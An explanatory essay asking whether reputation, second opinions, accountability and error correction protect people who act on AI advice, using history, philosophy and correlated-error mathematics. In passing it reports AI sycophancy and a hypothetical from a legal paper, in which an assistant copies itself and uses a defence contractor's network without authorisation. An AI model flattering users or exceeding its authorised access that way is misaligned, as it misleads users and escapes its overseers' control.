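# Whether the safeguards on human advice also work for AI advisors

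## How people act on advice from those they do not trust

People regularly act on advice from doctors, lawyers, mechanics and financial advisors they barely know. They can often do so safely because of four safeguards: reputation, diversity of sources, accountability and error correction. An advisor with a bad reputation loses customers, a client with doubts can ask someone else, courts and licensing boards can punish negligence, and people eventually discover many mistakes.

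The four safeguards all developed around human advisors. People now also turn to AI advisors, which are AI systems they consult for information, judgement or a recommendation before deciding. A few of these systems may come to serve much of the world and may make the same mistakes, and no individual is accountable for what they tell a particular user. It is an open question whether the safeguards still work under these conditions, and whether something else could replace them where they fail.

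### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains Annette Baier's test, which is that only trust leaves a person open to betrayal. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be angry when it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed them. Monitoring goes with reliance rather than trust. An employer who checks every invoice can depend on a bookkeeper without trusting the bookkeeper.

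To trust an advisor is to believe that the advisor cares about your interests. To rely on one is to act on the advice because bad advice would harm the advisor or because somebody would discover it. The political scientist Russell Hardin defines trust differently. In a passage that InterPARES Trust reproduces, he writes that I trust you when you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reason to take my interests into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to fantasise about. The women can rely on him for decent treatment, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. On this view, Hardin has described reliability rather than trust. Under either label, his mechanism matters for advice, and it requires an advisor who could lose a future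 relationship with the client.

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, such as trust in a friend, from social trust, such as trust in the post office. He expects people to confuse the two with AI, because a chatbot talks like a friend but is a service run by a company. What people say about trust is also a poor guide to what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated AI advisors as more trustworthy than human ones, but their donation decisions did not differ between the two.

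Cook, Hardin and Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that a society can function well with little trust because institutions secure much of the cooperation that would otherwise depend on it. In a small community, people keep their agreements to protect their reputations. State enforcement of contracts lets strangers trade, monitoring lets employers give workers great responsibility, and professional societies police their own members. They also argue that distrust can be useful because it motivates people to reduce their risks. Their example is the founders of the United States, who designed checks and balances because they distrusted government.

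But in a later volume, *Whom Can We Trust?*, the same three scholars write that wary citizens can keep officials responsive only if institutions are transparent enough to watch. They also warn that deep and widespread distrust of government can undermine institutions and lead to a general breakdown of cooperation. Public suspicion of AI companies is therefore not a problem in itself, as long as suspicious people have some way to check on them.

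### The four safeguards and what each needs

| Safeguard | What it is | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | What others know of an advisor's past conduct, which the advisor stands to lose by advising badly | An advisor with a lasting identity and something to lose |
| Diversity of sources | The chance to consult several independent sources | Sources whose mistakes do not tend to occur together |
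| Accountability | The power of others to make someone explain, pay for or stop bad advice | A person or organisation that others can identify and compel |
| Error correction | The process by which wrong advice comes to light and someone puts it right | Mistakes that become visible, and people who gain by exposing them |

The safeguards depend on one another. Reputation and accountability both need error correction, because a mistake that nobody discovers neither harms an advisor's reputation nor leads to a lawsuit. Error correction often starts when two sources disagree. If sources begin to make the same mistakes, second opinions become less useful, and the other safeguards may weaken too.

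These mechanisms operate across society. An individual choosing between experts faces a narrower problem, which Goldman (2001) set out in *Experts* in a form that philosophers still use. A layperson hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the subject directly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the layperson might use.

The experts' own arguments are the most obvious evidence for judging between them, but often the least helpful, because usually only an expert can check their premises. A layperson can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Quick, polished answers are weaker evidence, because a witness can be coached to give them.

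Agreement by other experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. The weight of a second expert's agreement depends on the probability that the second expert agrees when the first is right, divided by the probability that the second agrees when the first is wrong. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement is worthless as evidence. The same is true of someone who follows the first expert 80% or 40% of the time, if the rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. Agreement counts as evidence if the second expert is at least somewhat less likely to agree when the first is wrong than when the first is right, even if the second is not completely independent.

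Goldman treats credentials and ratings by other experts as a special case of agreement among experts, because established authorities certify people who share their methods and basic beliefs. Outsiders can more easily get evidence about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder to spot, because the colleagues an outsider might ask have it too.

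Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of their expertise. A layperson today cannot tell whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others do not. But people seldom have this record when they need it; a juror, for example, cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right. Some philosophers doubt the whole approach. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) denies that laypeople can reliably reach a better-justified judgement when choosing between experts. If this is correct, people depend even more on the safeguards around experts, because their own ability to choose between experts gives them little protection.

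### A second opinion from two surgeons and from two models

Suppose a surgeon recommends back surgery to a patient who has never met the surgeon before and knows that the surgeon earns a fee for operating.

Reputation gives the patient some protection, because the surgeon has worked in the same city for twenty years and the family doctors who refer patients there hear about bad results. The patient can also see another surgeon, at a hospital across town, who trained elsewhere and earns nothing from the operation. The two surgeons are not fully independent, because they read the same journals and follow the same guidelines, and they are less independent still if the second reads the first one's letter before looking at the scans. But the second may well catch a misread scan. The first surgeon is also accountable to the patient, who knows whom to complain about and whom to sue because the surgeon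 holds a licence, signs the notes and carries insurance. If the operation goes wrong, the patient feels it, a later surgeon sees it, and a lawyer has a reason to pursue it. Even here, error correction has a gap, because an unnecessary operation that heals well may never look like a mistake to anyone.

Suppose the patient now asks two AI models the same question. A model is a very large file of numbers. A company trains it by having computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until software that runs the file can turn questions into useful answers. The company that trains a model or offers it to the public is its provider. After training, the company loads copies of the file onto many machines. In an April 2024 comment reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Jason Clinton of the AI company Anthropic said that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same file, which never changes.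 Two patients who consult the same model at the same moment are in effect seeing one advisor, though the wording of the answers may vary because the software chooses words partly at random. Two apps with different names may also run the same model, so a patient who asks both may not be getting an independent second opinion.

Suppose the patient avoids this trap and picks models from two providers. Neither model has a practice to lose. The providers have reputations to protect, but one poor answer about a patient's back is unlikely to reach the newspapers. A provider may also replace the model within months, which makes its past conduct a weaker guide for the next patient. However, a known fault in one copy of a model is present in every copy. One patient's documented bad experience can therefore warn all other users of that model, whereas one surgeon's bad day reveals little about other surgeons.

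The second model's agreement is useful only if that model would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. If both models were trained on much the same text, they may make the same error, and the second opinion then adds little. The patient can also lead both models into the same error. AI systems tend to agree with or flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so a patient who tells both models how much they hope to avoid surgery may hear from both that surgery can wait. Going back to a human surgeon would help, provided the surgeon has not consulted one of the same models.

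Accountability starts with finding someone to hold responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and say that the first legal question must be "Which AI Did It?" In their opening story, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, the copies consult other companies' models, and they end up using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. By the time investigators arrive, some of the systems no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the plan. Arbel and colleagues separate "thin" identification, which ties each AI action to a human, from "thick" identification, which tells one AI agent apart from another so that legal penalties can fall on the right one. They propose a new kind of company that people own and AIs run. The patient with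 the bad back can identify the provider more easily, since its name is on the app, but tracing responsibility gets harder once an assistant passes the question to other models before it answers.

Error correction may be weakened most. A patient who skips a needed operation and slowly gets worse may never connect the decline with a conversation with an AI months earlier, and the hospital has no record of it. The AI's provider might see a pattern across a million such conversations, but only if it looked for one and knew how the patients fared. Once someone finds the fault, though, the provider can correct every copy of the AI at once, which is impossible with surgeons.

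### The argument and the opposing view

The case that the safeguards fail for AI advisors rests on eight premises.

1. Much of the safety of acting on strangers' advice comes from the four safeguards and not from the goodwill of advisors. (Empirical.)
2. Each safeguard works worse, or stops working, when its condition fails. (This follows largely from how the safeguards work; how much worse is an empirical matter.)
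3. A few models supply a large and growing share of the advice on which people act. (Empirical.)
4. Those models tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. (Empirical.)
5. Bad advice costs a model nothing and its provider little, and the people it harms can seldom make anyone answer for it. (Empirical, and partly a matter of law.)
6. Mistakes that models share come to light more slowly than the scattered mistakes of human advisors. (Empirical.)
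7. People do not notice that they have less protection, and do not rely on the advice less to make up for it. (Empirical.)
8. No substitute yet does the same work on the same scale. (Empirical, and liable to change.)
9. Therefore people who act on AI advice have less protection against its mistakes than they had with human advice, and one mistake can harm many of them at once. (Conclusion.)

The conclusion is about protection, not accuracy. A model might be right far more often than the average professional, and a patient may reasonably prefer an excellent advisor with weak safeguards to a mediocre one with strong safeguards. The argument is strongest where the remaining mistakes are rare but large, and shared by many users. It is much weaker if premise 4 is false, because a second model then offers a real second opinion even if nobody can sue the first.

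Those who reject the conclusion often begin by comparing AI advisors with the human experts they would replace. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) asks whether language models could replace the experts who advise democratic assemblies, and finds the human record "far from spotless". Experts misremember, overstate their certainty and resist admitting mistakes. Their peers press them to conform, and interest groups reward those who say convenient things. A model has biases from its training but no career to protect. Špecián adds that deliberation and majority voting guard against bad advice from either source, and suggests that assemblies could have models debate each other and offer dissenting opinions. This is a good reply as long as members bring separate judgements to the vote, because if most of them have asked the same model, the vote counts one opinion many times.

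A different reply concerns premise 5. It holds that the advisor that matters is the company, and companies last, own property and appear in court. Schneier insists that a human is always responsible for what an AI does. He wants the law to treat the firms behind AI as it treats doctors and lawyers, with a duty to act in the client's interest and penalties large enough to change behaviour. Public models, accountable to voters as well as to the market, would be a counterweight to corporate ones. Schneier also says the market will not make these changes on its own. The reply therefore shows that accountability for AI advice is possible, but not how much of it exists.

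The most ambitious reply is that premise 8 will not stay true for long. All copies of a model are identical, so testing one tests them all, which is impossible in any human profession. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), points out that researchers can control what information an AI has seen and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Finnveden proposes longer track records on real questions, and independent evaluators who publish reports on how truthful popular AIs are. Rival political groups could also examine the same system, or train their own and see whether the answers converge. The AI researcher Carl Shulman told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AI could be more transparent than people are. If all this worked, AI advisors would face stricter checks than any surgeon does. However, Goldman's condition still applies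 to the rival systems. Their agreement is evidence that an answer is true only if they would have been less likely to agree on a false one, and systems trained on the same material may not meet that condition, even if their makers have different politics.

### Why the question matters for the long term

Several writers hope that governments and companies will take AI advice on their most important decisions, including decisions about AI itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when trustworthy AI advisors could have told local officials in Wuhan to report the outbreak promptly and shown leaders in Washington that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was holding up testing. They could also have argued for spending ten times as much on early vaccines. Politicians could have cited the advice to deflect blame for unpopular choices. The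 80,000 Hours summary of the interview adds that if AI advice proved reliable, ignoring it might come to be seen as unacceptable.

Both effects would help when the advice is good, but they would also weaken two safeguards. An official who can point to the AI's advice is less accountable for the decision, and one who would be disgraced for not following that advice is less likely to object when it is wrong. Shulman acknowledges that it is hard to know when to trust such advice, and asks who would believe ChatGPT if it recommended rules favourable to OpenAI, the company that made it. His best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding, but he also expects things to turn out either much better or much worse overall than they are today.

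In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that reliable AI advisors for every government and citizen would warn people if an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capability once AI systems can design better ones) were dangerous, so that humanity could agree to avoid it. The plan requires the advisors to share methods of reasoning, so that people on different sides can accept one another's conclusions. Shared methods make coordination easier, but they also make the advisors' errors less likely to be independent. Agreement does no harm when the advisors are all right, but a mistake in the common method would reach every government together, with no dissenting advisor to reveal it. Goldhaber gives other reasons for doubt, including that it may be too hard to confirm that the advice is wise and that AI companies have a motive to play down catastrophic risks.

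Finnveden argues in an essay for Forethought that such a mistake could last, because people who start with poor methods for finding the truth are badly placed to recognize better ones. Finnveden would therefore like AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong AI advice at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

Other patients and surgeons can learn from a failed operation. But a decision to let AI systems improve themselves without limit, or to hand over control of an army, might allow no second attempt, so correcting errors after the harm would be too late. Track records are also of limited help, because such decisions have few precedents on which to score an advisor. As a partial solution, Finnveden suggests training a capable model only on old data, asking it to forecast what happened next, and comparing its answers with the historical record. This would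 measure long-range judgement without waiting decades, although a model that did well on the past could still be wrong about an unprecedented event.

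## What history shows about the safeguards on human advice

All four safeguards have sometimes failed with human advisors, so it would be wrong to compare AI advisors with a world in which human advice was always safe. Historians, economists and medical researchers have studied the successes and failures, and their work gives some idea of when each safeguard works.

### Reputation among medieval traders and on eBay

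In the eleventh century, a merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a long voyage by having another trader sell his goods in Sicily. That trader could then report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The merchant, like anyone who takes advice, had to act on the word of someone who knew more than he did.

The economic historian Avner Greif described one solution in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989). He studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the western part of the Muslim world, and argued that they formed a "coalition" whose members hired only each other as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. An agent who stole from one merchant would therefore lose the business of all of them.

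In Greif's model, even a merchant who had lost nothing has a reason to join the boycott. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by cheating again, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant does better by hiring an agent with a clean record, as long as he expects the others to do the same.

The evidence comes from hundreds of letters that survived in the storeroom of a Fustat synagogue. After word spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled another Maghribi's money, he complained in a letter that nobody would go into business with him. Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo sold another merchant's pepper cheaply and later got a higher price for his own. He shared the gain, although no law required it, and Greif thinks he did so to protect his reputation among the other traders.

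Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, arguing that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. The Maghribis did business with outsiders and used both Jewish and Muslim courts, and the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Informal cooperation between traders usually accompanied one or more formal partnerships.

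Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders* (2012) that he had never denied that the traders used courts. His question was whether courts could keep a distant agent honest, and in all the works his critics cited, he counted only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. The two sides also disagree about translation. Abūn complained about what someone had heard in a *majlis*, which Edwards and Ogilvie take to mean a court of law and Greif takes to mean any hall where people gathered.

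The letters are good evidence that news of misconduct spread and lost people business, but weaker evidence that reputation alone could have deterred misconduct. Greif himself says the courts helped, because they made cheating public and helped to define what counted as cheating. Innocent people could also lose business. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his business.

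Reputation of this kind is hard to extend to a large society, where people cannot all watch one another. In *Internet Capital* (2004), Hardin points out that clients also often cannot judge what they are paying for. He says his own students could tell how entertaining their teachers were, but often not whether they were competent. Reputations based on such opinions would reward teachers for being entertaining.

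Online marketplaces try to give strangers the kind of information that the Maghribis got from letters. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established eBay dealer in old postcards, with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He prepared 200 pairs of matching lots and opened seven new seller accounts with no ratings. He chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which to sell under a new one. He gave all buyers the same service and listed the two lots in different weeks so that bidders would not notice the pairing.

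Resnick and colleagues dropped two pairs because of pricing mistakes. In the remaining 198, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. After allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to almost 19%.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new accounts one or two negative ratings for selling items that did not match their descriptions. Buyers were willing to pay these accounts as much as new accounts with clean records. They should probably have been warier, because in earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of sales, compared with 2.50% for similar sellers who already had one complaint.

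In the postcard experiment, buyers rewarded a long good record but overlooked an early warning. The experiment did not test whether the reward keeps sellers honest. A seller with a bad record could also open a new account, and might lose only about 8% on each sale. Postcards are also easy to judge because the buyer can inspect them when they arrive, whereas someone who takes advice about a pension may wait thirty years to find out whether it was good.

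### Malpractice law and the quality of care

A client harmed by bad advice can sue even if the advisor's reputation survives. Researchers have studied the effects of such lawsuits most closely in medicine, where most studies have found that they improve the quality of care little or not at all.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether a higher risk of being sued goes with better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. Of 16 studies of obstetric care, nine found no link and seven found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

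Most of these studies compare places or periods with more and less legal risk. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) makes a sharper comparison, between active-duty American service members, who could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, and their families, who were treated in the same hospitals and could sue. Spending on inpatient care was about 5% lower when doctors were immune from lawsuits, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit led doctors to do more without making patients any safer. But the doctors could still be held to account by superiors, licensing bodies and colleagues, so the study does not show what would happen if nobody could do so.

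The effect is weak partly because few injured patients sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined about 30,000 patient records from New York hospitals in 1984 and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Insurance also pays most of the damages, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on the doctor's own record. Courts and insurers are better at sorting the claims they receive. Studdert and colleagues (2006) reviewed 1,452 closed claims and found that patients received payment in 73% of the cases involving an injury from a medical error and 28% of those involving no error.

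Lawsuits may have helped most as a source of information. A single lawsuit may do little to change one doctor, but a specialty that reviews thousands of claims together can find mistakes its members share. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists began collecting insurers' files on closed claims. They found that many of the worst injuries came from patients not getting enough oxygen, and judged that better monitoring would have prevented most of these. The profession adopted monitoring standards in the same period, and anaesthesia became much safer, although better drugs and training also contributed.

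### How two outsiders corrected the consensus on stomach ulcers

For much of the twentieth century, doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused most stomach and duodenal ulcers, and that bacteria could not live in the stomach for long. In 1954, the American physician Eddy Palmer seemed to settle the second point when he examined stomach samples from more than a thousand patients and reported no resident bacteria. But he had used a stain that shows bacteria poorly. Later specialists relied on his finding, so their agreement added little to it, as in Goldman's example of a guru and his followers, though here everyone involved was competent and sincere.

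Robin Warren, a hospital pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician who needed a research project, joined him in 1981. In 1982 they grew the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the laboratory. Many specialists were sceptical. In 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but this did not show that the bacteria caused ulcers.

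A treatment trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988 provided stronger evidence. Within a year of healing, ulcers returned in 21% of the patients who had been cleared of the bacteria and 84% of those who still carried them. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Neither Warren nor Marshall had built a career on the acid theory. Warren's job was to examine stomach samples, and Marshall had yet to establish his reputation. The companies that sold acid-reducing drugs, which many patients took for years, had much less reason to look for a cure. Independence and ambition would not have been enough without evidence that others could check. Any hospital that examined stomachs could take a sample, use a suitable stain and look for the bacteria, and researchers in several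 countries soon did so. Even under these good conditions, the correction took about twelve years from the first culture to the official recommendation. Some of that delay was reasonable, because doctors needed trials before they changed how they treated patients.

### The credit rating agencies before 2008

The closest human precedent for a world that relies on a few AI models is the market for credit ratings before the financial crisis. A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, and triple-A is the highest grade. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issued nearly all the ratings that mattered.

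In the years before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and sold them to investors around the world. No investor could check every borrower's income and property. The New York Times explained in 2008 that credit ratings made such checks unnecessary, because they let people who knew nothing about the loans buy the securities with confidence.

Banks divided each pool of mortgages into slices. The lowest slices took the first losses, so the top slice could be safe even if many borrowers were risky. This works only if the borrowers do not all default together. Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each mortgage has a 32% chance of default in a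 slump and a 2% chance otherwise. Each mortgage still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the top slice now loses money about one time in ten.

The credit rating agencies knew that many mortgages could default at once, but they underestimated the risk. Their models drew on decades in which American house prices had not fallen sharply across the whole country at the same time. An investor who compared two agencies' ratings was therefore comparing forecasts with the same weakness.

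In 2006, a second opinion would have reassured investors in a security called GSAMP 2006-S5 without making them any safer. The New York Times (2008) traced the security, which Goldman Sachs assembled from $338 million of second mortgages to risky borrowers. Both Moody's and S&P rated its safest slice triple-A in August 2006. Moody's cut that slice to the lowest investment grade a year later and to "junk" in December 2007.

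This was not an isolated case. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, used Moody's as its case study. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes these figures from one of the commission's hearings. Moody's gave a triple-A rating to 42,625 residential mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 alone it gave that rating to 9,029, more than 30 every working day, when very few American companies held the same grade. The 2006 group was worth $869 billion, and 83% of those securities were later downgraded.

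A downgrade is a change in the agency's opinion, however, and the investor may still get most of the money back. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) tracked pre-crisis American mortgage securities without government-backed guarantees and found that the triple-A ones had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. By that measure, the 83% figure overstates how wrong the original ratings were. But many holders had borrowed heavily and could not wait years for repayment, and triple-A securities built from the lower slices of other mortgage pools did far worse.

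#### Why the safeguards failed

The credit rating agencies had reputations that went back decades, and their business depended almost entirely on them. But the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings, and a bank that disliked one agency's view could hire another. Competition therefore gave the agencies a reason to be lenient, when it should have given investors a choice of independent sources.

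The business was also very profitable. The chair of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which spent two years on the subject, said that the three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. Staffing did not keep up with this growth. *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*, on *Risk* magazine's website, reported that examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found all three agencies struggling with the number of deals. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that documents released by the Senate panel show Moody's and S&P failed to act on internal warnings about the mortgage market.

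Moody's gave a more innocent explanation in its testimony. It said that it had published warnings about risky mortgages from July 2003 but had not foreseen how fast and how far they would deteriorate, and that it was "far from alone" in this. The two explanations could both be true. The fees gave the agencies a reason not to look harder, but most banks and regulators made the same mistake without being paid to rate anything, which suggests that a different fee arrangement would not have prevented all of it.

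Many customers could not easily stop using the credit rating agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that some investors had to use the agencies' ratings, and that rules on how much capital banks must hold depended on them. An agency could keep this business even if the quality of its ratings fell.

Accountability was weak because the rating agencies had long argued in court that their ratings were opinions, which the First Amendment protected much as it protects newspaper editorials, and judges often agreed. In 2009 a federal judge in New York rejected this defence in a case where an agency had given its rating only to a select group of investors. S&P agreed to pay federal and state authorities $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's agreed to pay them about $864 million in 2017, about a decade after most of the harm.

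A few people, including the hedge fund managers Michael Burry and John Paulson, discovered the error in time by examining the mortgages themselves, and they bet against them. Like Warren and Marshall, they had not staked their careers on the accepted view, and they stood to gain a great deal if it was wrong. But an investor who finds a mispriced security profits by trading on it quietly, so these bets did little to warn anyone else.

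According to HousingWire, the Senate panel concluded that the rating agencies helped to set off the collapse of the market when they finally corrected their ratings with mass downgrades. Thousands of institutions had relied on the same ratings and tried to sell at the same time. If one adviser had misled only one client, that client could have sold without trouble.

The Commission's majority concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. Four of its ten members dissented from the report, and the majority also blamed heavy borrowing, lax supervision and poor management at the banks. Bad ratings were probably necessary for a crisis of this kind, but they would have done much less harm if investors had borrowed less.

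#### What reform changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC office to inspect the credit rating agencies every year. It also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, so that fewer investors would have to use them. But issuers still paid for their own ratings, as Insurance Journal noted the following year, so the main conflict of interest remained. The Senate panel wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by accuracy, which would have given investors a public track record, but the SEC has not published such a ranking. The same three agencies still issue more than nine in ten American ratings.

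One attempt to make credit rating agencies more accountable failed within days. The Dodd-Frank Act exposed the agencies to liability as experts whenever an issuer included their ratings in the official documents for a new security. The agencies refused to let issuers include them. Some securities could not legally go on sale without a rating in those documents, so the market for them stalled, and the SEC suspended the requirement to include one. A market that depends on a few advisors may be unable to impose terms that those advisors dislike.

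Stronger penalties also had side effects. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law passed. Afterward, the rating agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. The ratings did not become more accurate. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being pessimistic, much as doctors may protect themselves by ordering extra tests.

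### How far the human cases apply to AI advisors

We can learn more from these cases about the conditions for success than about how often people meet them, because historians and investigators choose dramatic events and don't hold inquiries into ratings that turned out to be right. In the successful cases, the Maghribi merchants, the eBay buyers and the ulcer researchers could all find out when something had gone wrong and tell others. The safeguards did little where people found out late or kept what they knew to themselves.

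AI providers resemble the rating agencies in that a few firms use similar methods and data to advise a great many people who cannot check the work. But banks bought favourable ratings for their own products, whereas many people pay for an AI advisor that they use themselves. This removes the most obvious motive for bias, although a provider may still profit from telling users what they want to hear. Ratings were also public, so investigators could count the downgrades afterwards. Most AI advice is given in private conversations, so outsiders cannot compile a similar record. However, researchers can rerun a model, which they cannot do with a rating committee from 2006.

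The human cases are least informative about how an advisor responds to punishment. Khallūf shared his profit because he expected other traders to hear about it, and the rating agencies became more pessimistic because they feared penalties. A fine or a scandal can improve an AI model's advice only by changing what the provider does. Many companies have changed their products under such pressure, but none of those products answered questions on almost every subject.

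## Mathematical models of advisors who make the same mistakes

Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied how much a second opinion helps when advisors tend to make the same mistakes, as the rating agencies did before 2008. This depends mainly on how accurate each advisor is and how strongly their errors are correlated. Most of the results apply to both human advisors and AI models.

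### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first important result in 1785. He considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, where each member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and the members' mistakes are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three, 94.2% in a group of five and 98.0% in a group of nine.

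Members' votes are independent if knowing whether one member was right doesn't help you predict whether another was. Votes may not be independent even when members never speak to each other, because the votes can have common causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. For example, a witness who lies convincingly can mislead the whole jury, and people who learned the same methods can make the same mistakes.

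Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the Condorcet jury theorem that allows for common causes. They assume that votes are independent given the circumstances voters share, and that those circumstances sometimes mislead most people. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. It approaches the share of questions on which the evidence favors the right answer, plus half the share on which it favors neither answer. If the evidence misleads people on one question in ten and helps them on the rest, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions, and even an enormous panel will be wrong on one question in ten.

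For AI models, one common cause of shared mistakes is shared training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies several models trained on one data set that happens to leave out a small group of people. Suppose the group makes up one person in 1,000 and the data set contains 1,000 people chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that the data set includes nobody from the group, and every model may then fail on them. Reducing that chance to 1% would take a data set of about 4,600 people. Training more models on the same data does not correct for the missing people, although it can help with mistakes caused by randomness in training.

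### The effective number of advisors

The effective number of advisors is the number of fully independent advisors who would be worth as much as a given group. If n advisors have errors with an average correlation of r, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Suppose n advisors each estimate the value of a house, and a buyer takes the average. If the estimates are not systematically too high or too low, the variance of an estimate's error is its average squared error. If each error has a variance of V and the errors are independent, the error of the average has a variance of V/n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, that variance is V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates would produce the same variance.

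Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 for surveys in which the people sampled tend to resemble one another. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the same reasoning to advice. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they asked how many independent experts would leave a decision-maker with the same error variance as a group of correlated ones. They found that the upper limits on what a correlated group can contribute tend to be "remarkably low".

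| Average correlation of errors | Three advisors are worth | Ten advisors are worth | No number is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r, so two independent advisors are as useful as an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Someone who already has one opinion gains more from one advisor who makes different mistakes than from a dozen who make the same ones.

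The formula assumes that all pairs of advisors are about equally correlated. It is exact for averages of estimates but only approximate for votes on yes-or-no questions. A high correlation does not show that advisors copied each other or learned from the same source, because people with nothing in common can get the same hard question wrong. When Kohli applied the formula to nine AI models acting as judges, the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

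### What a unanimous answer is worth

Suppose three advisors answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). All three therefore agree on 52% of questions, and when they agree they are right 98.5% of the time.

Now suppose that on 70% of questions all three advisors give a single shared answer, which is right 80% of the time. On the other 30% they answer independently, as before. Each advisor is still right 80% of the time, so a client who tested them separately would notice no change. But all three are now right on 71.4% of questions and all wrong on 14.2%. When they agree, they are right only 83% of the time, so about one unanimous answer in six is wrong. A client who assumed they were independent would expect one in 65.

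In this example, the correlation of errors equals the fraction of questions with a shared draw, which is 0.7, so the effective number of advisors is 1.25.

| Advisors who all agree | Chance they are right if independent | Chance they are right if they share a draw on 70% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 83.4% |
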